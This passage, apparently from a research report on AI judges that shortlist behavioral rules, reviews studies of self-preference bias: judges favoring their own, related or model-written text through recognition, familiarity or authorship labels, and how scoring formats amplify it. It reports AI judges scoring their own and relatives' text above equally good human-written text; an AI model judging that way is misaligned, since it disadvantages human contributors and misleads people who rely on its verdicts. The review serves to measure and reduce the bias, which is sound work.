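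The DBG score and the evaluator quality baseline would both work for rules if there were an agreed standard for which rule is better, which people could supply by voting on pairs. But the participants in Bell and colleagues' study saw almost no difference between individual principles from two quite different methods. The logistic model implies that a given bias has its largest effect when candidates are about equally good, which is also when human verdicts are least reliable. Researchers would need to collect many votes per pair or limit the test to pairs on which people clearly agree. Limiting the test takes fewer votes but leaves out the close calls that make up most of a shortlist.

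Of the two, the evaluator quality baseline would probably be less affected by unreliable verdicts. If people mistakenly mark some of a judge's own good rules as losers, the judge will rightly vote for them, and its harmful rate will look too high. The same mistakes would affect the losing rules of other drafters, so the subtraction should remove most of the error. However, this baseline requires several models to write a rule on the same issue, so that another model's rule can be swapped in.

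The column-wise contrast needs several drafters and several judges, but no standard. Rules are short, so comparing them takes little compute. If four models each wrote one rule on 200 issues, and four judges compared every pair in both orders, they would make 9,600 comparisons, about as many as in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues. Running it on a pipeline's own drafting prompts would show whether each judge gives its own rules more support than the other judges give them. All the experiments in this section used answers, summaries, translations or code, so the size of the effect for rules is unknown.

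The contrast detects only differences between judges. If all four judges like confident, tidy phrasing and one drafter writes that way, its rules will do well with every judge and the advantage will look like quality. A preference for model-written text over human text would also go unnoticed if every judge shared it. A pipeline could test for this by adding people as both a fifth drafter and a fifth judge. The table would then show whether the models gave human-written rules much less support than people did, but not whether the models undervalued those rules or people overvalued them.

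## Why a judge favors its own text

A table of judges and drafters could show that a Qwen judge gives Qwen's rules extra support, but not why. The cause matters because candidate rules are far shorter than the texts in most experiments, and a cause that affects how a judge rates a 300-word answer may have little effect on how it rates a ten-word rule. The judge may recognize its own writing and favor it for that reason. It may favor familiar wording whoever wrote it, in which case its own text benefits only because it is the most familiar. Or it may respond to a label that identifies the author.

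### Recognition

The recognition hypothesis goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers tested three models that are now old, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2, on summaries of news articles. Each model saw two summaries of the same article, one of its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, the researchers asked which summary the model had written and which it preferred, then repeated every question with the summaries in reverse order.

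GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance. To see whether GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was justified, the researchers had people compare the models' summaries. People preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in 57% of comparisons, GPT-4 to Llama 2 in 63%, and GPT-3.5 to Llama 2 in 58%. GPT-4's average preference for its own summaries was 0.71 on one dataset and 0.91 on the other, where 0.5 means no preference. Those averages include comparisons with human-written summaries, which the human evaluation left out, so they are not strictly comparable with the human results.

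The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. They report that 500 examples brought both models above 90% accuracy and that self-preference rose in line with recognition. As a control, they also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. These are the scores for GPT-3.5 on one-sentence summaries:

| Training | Recognition | Self-preference |
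|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Recognizing its own summaries, 10 examples | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Recognizing its own summaries, 500 examples | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Picking the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Picking the summary with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Picking the more readable summary | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The results for Llama 2 are less clear. After 500 examples, its recognition scores were only 0.45 and 0.59 on the datasets used for training. The scores average the model's confidence instead of counting correct answers, but it is hard to see how a model that is right over 90% of the time could average 0.45.

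Panickssery and colleagues argue that the link between self-recognition and self-preference is not a side effect of fine-tuning, because the control models fall on the same line as the others. But the similarity of the prompts could also explain this result. The prompts for all these tasks are nearly identical and ask for the answer "1" or "2", so a model trained to pick the longer summary may keep doing so whatever the question is. After that training on the second dataset, GPT-3.5 "recognized" its own summaries 17% of the time and preferred them 19% of the time, presumably because they were usually the shorter ones. The two scores moved together even though the training had nothing to do with authorship. A model that answers both questions the same way will land on the line whether or not recognition causes preference.

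Panickssery and colleagues do not claim to have proved that self-recognition causes self-preference. They think a proper test would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. They also had no independent standard of quality for each pair of summaries. Their training experiments concern a model's general ability to recognize its own text, so they cannot show that it favors a particular summary because it recognizes that summary.

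Later experiments cast doubt on how well models recognize their own text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by showing each one text at a time and asking whether it had written it. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no", since only one text in ten was their own. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right about 10% of the time, which is chance. At least 94% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of the texts.

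Detecting machine-written text in general is a different skill from recognizing one's own. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models whether a person or a machine had written each text. The newest models were right 94% of the time on average, but models were not consistently better or worse at detecting their own text than other models' text.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. Across 21 models, recognition was better when a model was given two texts side by side than when it was given one. It also depended heavily on the quality of the other text. Models tended to identify whichever text they judged better as their own, so they did very well against weaker models and worse than chance against stronger ones. This is a problem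 for the recognition hypothesis because the correlation can arise in reverse, with a judge identifying a text as its own because it rates the text highly.

Quality doesn't fully explain why judges favor their own text. St. Amand and colleagues used a public leaderboard based on human votes to estimate how often each judge would pick its own text over that of an equally strong model. In side-by-side comparisons, 21 of 23 model set-ups favored their own text more often than chance, 17 of them clearly. Some of this preference may reflect length or correctness, which the study did not control for.

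In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one, and still found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and self-preference. This can't be explained by judges claiming as their own, and preferring, answers that really were better. But judges may have wrongly thought their answers were better, and both claimed and preferred them for that reason.

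Training experiments come closer to a causal test. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognize their own text and then had them rank many models' answers to the same instructions. In the most effective setup, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places on average and a Qwen model by 0.45. A small Llama model mostly moved its own answers down. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS to label Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places.

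St. Amand and colleagues reason that if a judge prefers text it recognizes as its own, changing which text it recognizes should change which text it prefers, and it did. But the training may also have taught GPT-OSS to pick out Qwen's style when choosing between texts. The effect was largest when the training task most resembled the judging task, which also fits this explanation. The experiments show that developers can create self-preference by training recognition, but not that ordinary judges develop it this way.

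It may now be possible to test more directly whether a judge's rating changes when it identifies a text as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found a pattern in the model's internal activity related to authorship. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they could make the model claim or deny having written almost any text. Researchers could do the same while a judge rates quality and check whether the rating changes.

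### Recognition and text length

The closest evidence for something as short as a rule comes from summaries. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4's self-recognition score was 0.67 on a dataset of one-sentence summaries of at most 30 words, compared with 0.75 on a dataset of three- or four-line summaries. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 could tell its own summaries from human ones 61% of the time when they were one sentence long, and 57% of the time when they were longer. Models can therefore sometimes recognize their own text from one sentence, at least when the alternative is human text.

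Telling one model's text from another's is harder. Llama 3 did this fairly well at first, but it used length as a clue because its own texts were often longer. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of this ability. Candidate rules are nearly all one sentence long, so length is a weaker clue.

Longer texts don't reliably help a model recognize its own writing either. Bai and colleagues compared texts of about 100 and 500 words, and accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, partly because a Gemini model labeled most of the longer ones as its own. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (Leinonen and Denny, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could spot machine-written answers to university exercises. It flagged 64% of its own long reflections and 17% of the students', but on a question that called for one sentence, it flagged 30% of its own answers and 67% of the students'.

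The two exercises differed in what they asked for as well as in length, so short text may not be why GPT-4o failed. The programming exercises in the same study suggest that the task matters a great deal. GPT-4o's solutions to two of them were almost equally long, yet it flagged 5% of its solutions to one and 42% of its solutions to the other.

None of these studies used behavioral rules or compared, say, 8-word texts with 30-word texts. How length affects recognition within that range is unknown.

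### Familiarity

A judge could favor its own text without recognizing it. Language models work by giving each possible next word a probability, and perplexity measures how unexpected a whole text is to a particular model. If the model gave the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a model scores two rules that ask for roughly the same thing. It gives the four words of "Admit uncertainty when relevant" the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is about 3.2, as if each word had been picked from roughly three equally likely words. It gives the words of "Own up to guesswork" the probabilities 0.02, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.002, so the perplexity is about 18. (Real models split some words into pieces, which the example ignores.) A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model,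 because it wrote the text by picking words to which it gave high probability.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether this explains self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and had eight models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models.

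For the six open models, the researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judges' verdicts with people's. Four of the six favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to about the same degree whether or not one of the answers was their own. This is the best evidence that judges respond to familiarity rather than authorship. If authorship itself mattered, a judge's own answers should have won more often than equally familiar answers by other models. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, judging only answers that other models had written, also favored low-perplexity answers more than people did.

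Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-3.5 or for GPT-4, the model with the most bias, so they could not test the perplexity explanation on either. One of the four models that followed perplexity closely, an Open Assistant model, slightly underrated its own answers, which is unexpected if familiarity causes self-preference. Perplexity may also be a proxy for other qualities that judges favor, such as length or conventional phrasing.

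*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and output length than to perplexity. Awuni and colleagues note that other researchers have linked likelihood to biased judging. Some of the difference may be because the judges in the 2026 paper checked answers against lists of criteria instead of comparing two answers.

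Familiarity and recognition seem to be separate. When Llama 3 tried to identify its own text in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, its answers had little relation to perplexity, and in most cases it would have done better by relying on perplexity alone. A judge could therefore favor familiar wording even if it cannot recognize its own text.

Some evidence also suggests that familiarity grows with model size. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured models' certainty about the next word in different texts. Five models were each more certain on their own text than on any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models of around two billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. This would fit Roytburg and colleagues' finding that larger Qwen judges, but not the smallest, showed favoritism on everyday instructions. Larger models may also be better at recognizing their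 own text, so we can't tell from this pattern whether familiarity or recognition explains the favoritism.

### Labels

Panickssery and colleagues found early evidence that labels affect self-preference by adding a note after each summary saying which model or person had written it. On one-sentence summaries, GPT-4's preference for its own text was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped, so its preference mostly followed the label. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On longer summaries, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's preference only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2 did not respond to the labels on either dataset.

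When labels include model names, a judge may favor a name for its reputation as well as for being its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models choose from a shared pool of 200 story constraints, each a prewritten sentence describing an event, style, character or setting. Each model chose a set of 20 constraints 30 times. The same ten models then rated the 300 resulting sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

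Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's sets highly too. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. When the researchers included all ten judges and let the bias differ between them, the average self-preference was still not significant, but the judges varied widely. Some may therefore favor their own selections while others undervalue theirs.

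For the labeled test, the researchers paired a set the judge had selected with one selected by another model, using pairs that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge then rated each set under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label. Neither who had made the selection nor whether the label was true had a significant effect.

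All ten judges scored sets higher under the "own" label. Six raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" work, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for others' work, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but "own" work less.

Chae and colleagues also found the effect when they repeated the test with research proposals instead of stories. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, though it slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

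Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity cannot be a major cause in their setting, because each model made characteristic selections and should have found its own selections the most familiar. This argument is weaker for candidate rules, because every model in the study chose from the same sentences. That design removed differences in how familiar the wording was, which is what Wataoka and colleagues had measured. The blind result suggests that judges do not, on average, favor their own choice of content, but it leaves open whether they favor their own phrasing.

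### What each explanation predicts for a short rule

A rule such as "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner" contains almost nothing that could identify its author. If judges favor their own text mainly because they recognize it, self-preference should be weak when a judge compares single rules without authorship labels. It could return when the judge compares whole lists, because ten rules of ten words each make a 100-word text, with habits of structure and emphasis that no single rule reveals. The judge might also claim to have written whichever rule it rates highest, but that claim would be a result of its preference, not a cause.

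Familiarity can affect how a judge rates even a single sentence, where one word can matter much more than in a long answer. If a word to which the judge assigns a probability of 0.1 is replaced with one at 0.001, the perplexity of an eight-word rule rises by 78% (100^(1/8) ≈ 1.78), while that of a 200-word answer rises by about 2%. If judges respond to perplexity in short text as they do in long text, a nurse's rule could lose support because of one precise hospital term, while a blander version with the same meaning would not. Nobody has shown this for rules, but it seems the most likely way for self-preference to persist in text this short.

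An authorship label can bias a judge however short the text is, and GPT-4's results on summaries hint that labels may matter more when there is little text to judge. Labels have no effect if the judge never sees them, but a pipeline can reveal authorship without one. If a model drafts rules and then scores them in the same conversation, the drafts appear as its own earlier messages.

A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. For several hundred issues, a Qwen model and a GPT model would each write a rule, and the Qwen model would judge the pairs without labels. Researchers would look only at pairs in which the two rules had equal perplexity for the Qwen judge and people rated them equally good. If the judge still favored its own rules, familiarity as measured by perplexity could not fully explain the preference. Repeating the comparisons with true and swapped labels would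 show how much the label adds. The test requires the judge's word probabilities, which are easy to get from open models but often unavailable to outsiders for closed ones.

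## Related models and model-written text in general

A pipeline can have one model write the rules and a different model judge them. Whether this removes the bias depends on whose text the judge prefers. If a Qwen judge favors only its own text, any other model can replace it, even an older Qwen. If it favors text from any Qwen model, the replacement has to come from another family. If language models in general favor model-written text, a rule written by a nurse is at a disadvantage whichever model judges it.

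### Judging a relative's text

The cleanest evidence of family preference comes from the crossed experiment by Awuni and colleagues, in which judges saw answers from other models in their family but never their own. On the column-wise score, the advantage for a judge's own family was 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. The average was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

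The researchers checked in several ways whether quality could explain the lift. They fitted a regression that predicts a judge's support for an answer from whether the judge and the writer belong to the same model family. The family coefficient was 0.270, so a shared family multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.31. The coefficient did not fall when they added estimates of answer quality, length and similarity of style (it was 0.301 with every control included).

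Those quality estimates came from the same four judges, so three language-processing researchers also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The study excluded one of the three for unreliable labels. On pairs where the other two agreed, adding their verdict moved the coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382, so the human verdicts don't explain the lift either. But these two agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs, and labels this noisy could miss small differences in quality.

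The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. The average lift was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge, whose score may partly reflect good discernment, lowers the average to 3.7 points.

Position bias, by contrast, can lower the measured family preference. The judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8%. Those pairs count as ties, so any family preference in them doesn't show up in the average. On the pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected estimate, because the Qwen judge supplies many more of those pairs than the Gemma judge does.

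The most obvious possible cause is familiarity. The researchers measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to the judge. Judges typically assigned each word or word piece a probability of about 0.50 in their own family's answers and 0.25 in the others (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Adding this measure to the regression lowered the family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, so the odds multiplier fell from 1.35 to 1.12.

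Awuni and colleagues reject the conclusion that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can shift when a variable is added, even if that variable isn't a cause. A single trait could also make an answer both predictable and good. A causal test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. Almost any candidate rule is shorter than 400 characters, so a pipeline with access to a judge's word probabilities could at least record how predictable each full rule is to the judge.

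A regression study reached similar conclusions about some families but not others. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts and then rate all the answers. Three trained people also rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The regression is roughly

judge's score = constants + *β* × human score + self-preference + family preference

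The constants allow for lenient and strict judges, and *β* measures how closely a judge follows the human scores. The self-preference term applies only to the judge's own answers and the family term only to answers by its relatives, so a judge's favoritism toward itself can't inflate the estimate of its favoritism toward its family.

GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their own families higher than the human ratings warranted, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. This family preference didn't always occur with self-preference. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, even though the Claude judges favored one another's answers, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The effects were small. Self-preference was around 0.02, when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but that is about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

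The human ratings are the weak point here too, because agreement between raters, corrected for chance, averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect. As Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge, if the ratings missed real differences in quality, those differences could appear as favoritism in the regression. The pattern held when they used scores from an uninvolved model family as the standard and when they removed the weakest models. Llama's family preference, though still positive, was the smallest in the four-family experiment, which is also some reassurance.

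Not every study finds that judges favor text from their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compare feedback written by smaller models from the same families. The Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other two judges did, and the Llama judge 2.6 points higher, but the Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower. The Qwen judges in both experiments were Qwen 2.5 models, so the direction of the preference seems to depend on the task.

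The Gemma judge gave Llama's feedback a win rate 5.1 points lower than the other judges did, a bigger difference than its preference for its own family. A judge from a different family than the drafter may not favor the drafter's text, but may still score it lower because of its style.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek v3.2 to judge diagrams of causes and effects that other models had extracted from academic papers. It scored diagrams by DeepSeek R1 no more favorably than those by other model families. The judge compared each diagram with the paper and with a diagram by the paper's own authors, which left little room for the judge's own preferences. A judge comparing two candidate rules has no such material to check them against.

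### Judging a model trained on a relative's text

A model can also be related to a judge through its training data. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and they rarely disclose all of it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge favors a "student" model trained on the judge's own text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of a small Mistral model and a Qwen model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

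The preference leakage score is easy to misread because it is a relative difference rather than a difference in percentage points. Suppose the GPT-4o judge gives the GPT-trained student a 60% win rate against the Gemini-trained student, and the Gemini judge gives it 40%. The GPT-4o judge's figure is 10 points above the two judges' average of 50%, which makes it 20% higher than the average. The Gemini judge's figure for its own student is also 20% higher than the average, so the score is 20%.

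The score is therefore a relative difference between two judges, not the number of points by which either one inflates a student's win rate. It equals the gap between the judges in percentage points when the students are evenly matched, but the same gap produces a score more than one and a half times as large when one student wins about 80% of the time. The calculation has no outside standard, so the score can't be used to tell which judge is closer to the truth.

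With Mistral students and GPT and Gemini judges, the score depended strongly on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new instructions | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student trained on the judge's text wrote the training answers for a second student. The second student was not trained on the judge's text directly, but the judge favored it almost as strongly as the first. In the family tests, the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training data. For example, GPT-4 Turbo judged a student of GPT-4o in the "same series" test, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo judged one in the "different series" test.

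A judge might thus treat an open model trained on its text more favorably than a model from its own developer. But the 2.8% score for different series is not strong evidence that judges don't favor distantly related models. The judges in that test were older models, and if they were also less discerning, their verdicts would be closer to even, which alone would lower the score.

When GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, the score was close to zero (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students), while every pair that included Gemini scored between 16.4% and 27.9%. A score near zero means only that the two judges agreed on average. Perhaps neither favored its own student, or perhaps both favored the same style. Either way, replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the judge would have changed little, even though they come from different developers.

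The judges identified their own students' text with only 30% to 53% accuracy. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had learned recognizable patterns. To find out which patterns mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the score fell from a new baseline of 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, changing the wording made almost no difference. A one-sentence rule has almost no formatting and little room for style, so leakage may be weaker for rules than for answers.

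The score also depends on how the drafter learned from the other model. Training directly on the model's answers gave the 23.6% score, while training on its preferences between answers gave 5.2%. Putting a few of its answers in the prompt as examples gave −2.7%. So showing a drafter some of another model's rules is probably much less of a concern than using a drafter trained on that model's text.

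### Model-written text against human-written text

All of these comparisons are between models, whereas *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) compares model-written with human-written text. It adapts a method from research on hiring discrimination, in which employers see identical applications under different names. The researchers collected 109 products from an online shop and 100 scientific papers. For each product, GPT-4 reduced the seller's description to a list of facts, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new description from the list. For each paper, one of these models wrote a new abstract from the full text, about as long as the original.

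Eight models then chose between the human and the model-written versions. The prompts asked which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review, and did not mention the quality of the writing. Research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what. These are the shares that chose the model-written version:

| | GPT-3.5's text | GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
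| Products, eight models | 52–79% | 53–95% |
| Products, people | 29% | 28% |
| Abstracts, eight models | 50–67% | 52–82% |
| Abstracts, people | 46% | 60% |

The lowest figure in each range comes from a small Qwen model that barely distinguished between the versions. The other seven models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 83% of the time, while people mostly preferred the sellers' own. Laurito and colleagues think this is probably discrimination against human writers, though they concede that the models might be better than people at choosing products.

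The researchers call the result for abstracts inconclusive. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so the models may have been responding partly to better writing. The human sample was small, and they describe it as preliminary.

Position bias may also hide some of the preference, even though every pair appeared in both orders. If a judge picks the first option regardless of content 80% of the time, and picks model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks model-written text only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%).

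The study appeared in revised form in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, with 250 film summaries as a third dataset. Yu then wrote a letter about the broader implications for decision-making systems, and the original team replied, discussing datasets, human judges and future research. The human judges matter because the gap between models and people counts as bias only if people's choices are a fair standard. In the revised study, people chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, up from 28% in the earlier version, but still far less often than the five models tested, which chose them 77% to 95% of the time.

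### A shared taste or a taste for their own text?

The revised study can also show whether models favored their own writing, because the same five models wrote the texts and chose between them. If GPT-4 favors its own text, it should choose that text over human text more often than other models do. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by rebuilding the results from the public data, which contain 21,828 valid choices.

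For each dataset, the results form a table with five writers and five judges. The own-model premium is the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other twenty. Each writer and each judge has exactly one own-text cell, so a writer's general appeal and a judge's general liking for model-written text both cancel out. The last column shows how likely the test was to detect a true premium of five points:

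| | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Premium (points) | Chance of detecting 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | 1.3 | 82% |
| Abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 88% |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | 5.4 | 42% |
| Combined | | | 1.9 | 97% |

To check whether the 1.9-point advantage could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of them produced an advantage at least as large as the real one. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points. Of all the judges, a writer's own model rated it most favorably in 4 of 15 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance.

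The paper's subtitle reports "No Detectable Own-Model Premium". The combined data had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points, so they make a large premium unlikely but can't rule out one of two or three points. A preference as strong as the family coefficient of 0.299 in the four-family study would raise a 78% share to about 83% and a 61% share to about 68%. An own-model preference that strong would probably have been detected in this paper's data, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

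The film result is harder to dismiss, but the data seem too noisy to support a conclusion either way. The premium of 5.4 points is about the size of the family lifts, and only 8 of the 120 reassignments matched it. Żatuchin seems right to argue against treating every choice as independent, which would make the premium look highly significant, because the cells vary much more than independent choices would. GPT-3.5, for example, chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run and 70% in another, and often failed to give a valid answer.

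The data provide even less evidence about family preference, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models from the same developer. They chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than expected overall, but this figure is based on only two cells per dataset. Żatuchin cites a clinical study by Philipp and colleagues in which judges favored related models by 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family. The reanalysis therefore can't contradict findings like these. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

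Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the company has a business interest in whether models share one taste. The underlying counts are public, so others can check the calculations.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests when a premium might appear. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved by search and one written by a model. The models relied on their own passages 14.8 points more than on other models' passages, though the effect was nearly as large for passages by related models. A model's own passage repeats the answer the model would already give, so the preference may come from agreement with the content rather than from style.

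Candidate rules resemble these passages more than they resemble product descriptions. Descriptions of the same product start from the same facts, but a rule expresses a view about how an assistant should behave, and the model that wrote it may apply the same view when judging. In their blind test, Chae and colleagues found that judges did not, on average, prefer their own choice of story constraints. Nobody has run the equivalent test on rules, where models' preferences may be stronger.

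### When a different judge helps

Adding the two preferences together gives a rough estimate of how much a new judge helps. Suppose a Qwen judge compares an older Qwen model's rule with a nurse's, and people find the two equally good. Suppose also that the judge favors model-written text by 15 percentage points, which is within the range that most of the models showed for GPT-4's abstracts, and its own family by another 7, about the average in the four-family study. It would then pick the older Qwen model's rule 72% of the time. Switching to a judge from an unrelated family would remove the family preference, but the new judge would still pick that rule 65% of the time.

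The new judge also has to be unrelated to every drafter in the pool. If GPT and Qwen models both wrote candidates, replacing a Qwen judge with a GPT judge shifts the advantage from Qwen's candidates to GPT's. Models from different developers can also be related, since an open model from another company may have been trained on GPT text. The comparison of judges and drafters described earlier can reveal this if the judges disagree, even when the training data is undisclosed.

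Neither that comparison nor a change of judge helps when all the judges share a preference. In the revised study by Laurito and colleagues, the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, but chose GPT-3.5's only 55% to 76% of the time. The difference was much smaller among people, who chose GPT-4's descriptions 36% of the time and GPT-3.5's 29%.

The practical risk to human-written rules is greatest when a pipeline mixes them with model-written ones. In a public consultation, a participant who asks a chatbot to polish a proposal could gain an advantage over one who submits the same idea in their own words. Laurito and colleagues warn of a similar effect in markets, where having to pay for model-written text could act as a tax on taking part. Having one model rewrite every proposal would remove this advantage, but it might also remove precise wording,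 such as the nurse's hospital term, before any judge saw it.

The size of this disadvantage for rules is unknown. Product descriptions are sales copy and give a model many sentences to sound appealing, while a rule gives it about ten words. Researchers could measure the disadvantage by collecting rules written by people, having several models restate each one without changing its meaning, and asking people and models to choose between the versions. If people had no preference but judges from every model family preferred the restatements, changing the judge would not solve the problem.

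## Rating, pairwise ranking and checklists

The format of the judging task can also reduce or increase the influence of a judge's preferences. In direct rating, the judge scores one rule at a time. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two rules. In a rubric check, it answers yes or no to each criterion on a list, such as whether the rule is clear. Self-preference is stronger in some formats than in others, and each format turns verdicts into a shortlist differently.

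### From verdicts to a shortlist

Ratings need the least processing. The pipeline keeps every rule that scores above a cutoff, such as 4 out of 5, or the ten highest. A judge that scores every rule too high by the same amount will let too many past a fixed cutoff, but the top ten will not change. A bigger problem is that ratings of rules tend to bunch together. When Bell and colleagues had people rate single principles from 1 to 5, the averages for the two constitutions on nine different questions all fell between 3.9 and 4.6. If a model's ratings bunch as tightly, an extra few tenths of a point for its own rules would move them past many others, especially under a strict cutoff.

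In a rubric check, a program counts the criteria that each rule meets. Five yes-or-no criteria allow only six scores, so many rules will tie, and the pipeline needs a way to choose between them.

Pairwise verdicts need a further step to become a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each rule a positive number called its strength, *s*:

probability that rule *i* beats rule *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

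Suppose an unbiased judge compares three rules, A, B and C, 30 times per pair. A wins 44 comparisons in total, B wins 30 and C wins 16. A program looks for strengths that predict these totals, and 4, 2 and 1 fit exactly:

| Pair | Actual result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 20 of 30 | 30 × 4/(4 + 2) = 20 |
| B against C | B wins 20 of 30 | 30 × 2/(2 + 1) = 20 |
| A against C | A wins 24 of 30 | 30 × 4/(4 + 1) = 24 |

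Now suppose a different judge wrote B and favors it enough to double the odds that B wins any comparison. B's strength rises from 2 to 4, which ties it with A. The model fits the biased results as well as it fitted the fair ones, because it has only one number per rule and cannot separate quality from favoritism. The family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured multiplied the odds by about 1.35. That multiplier would raise B's strength from 2 to 2.7, past any rule with a strength in between.

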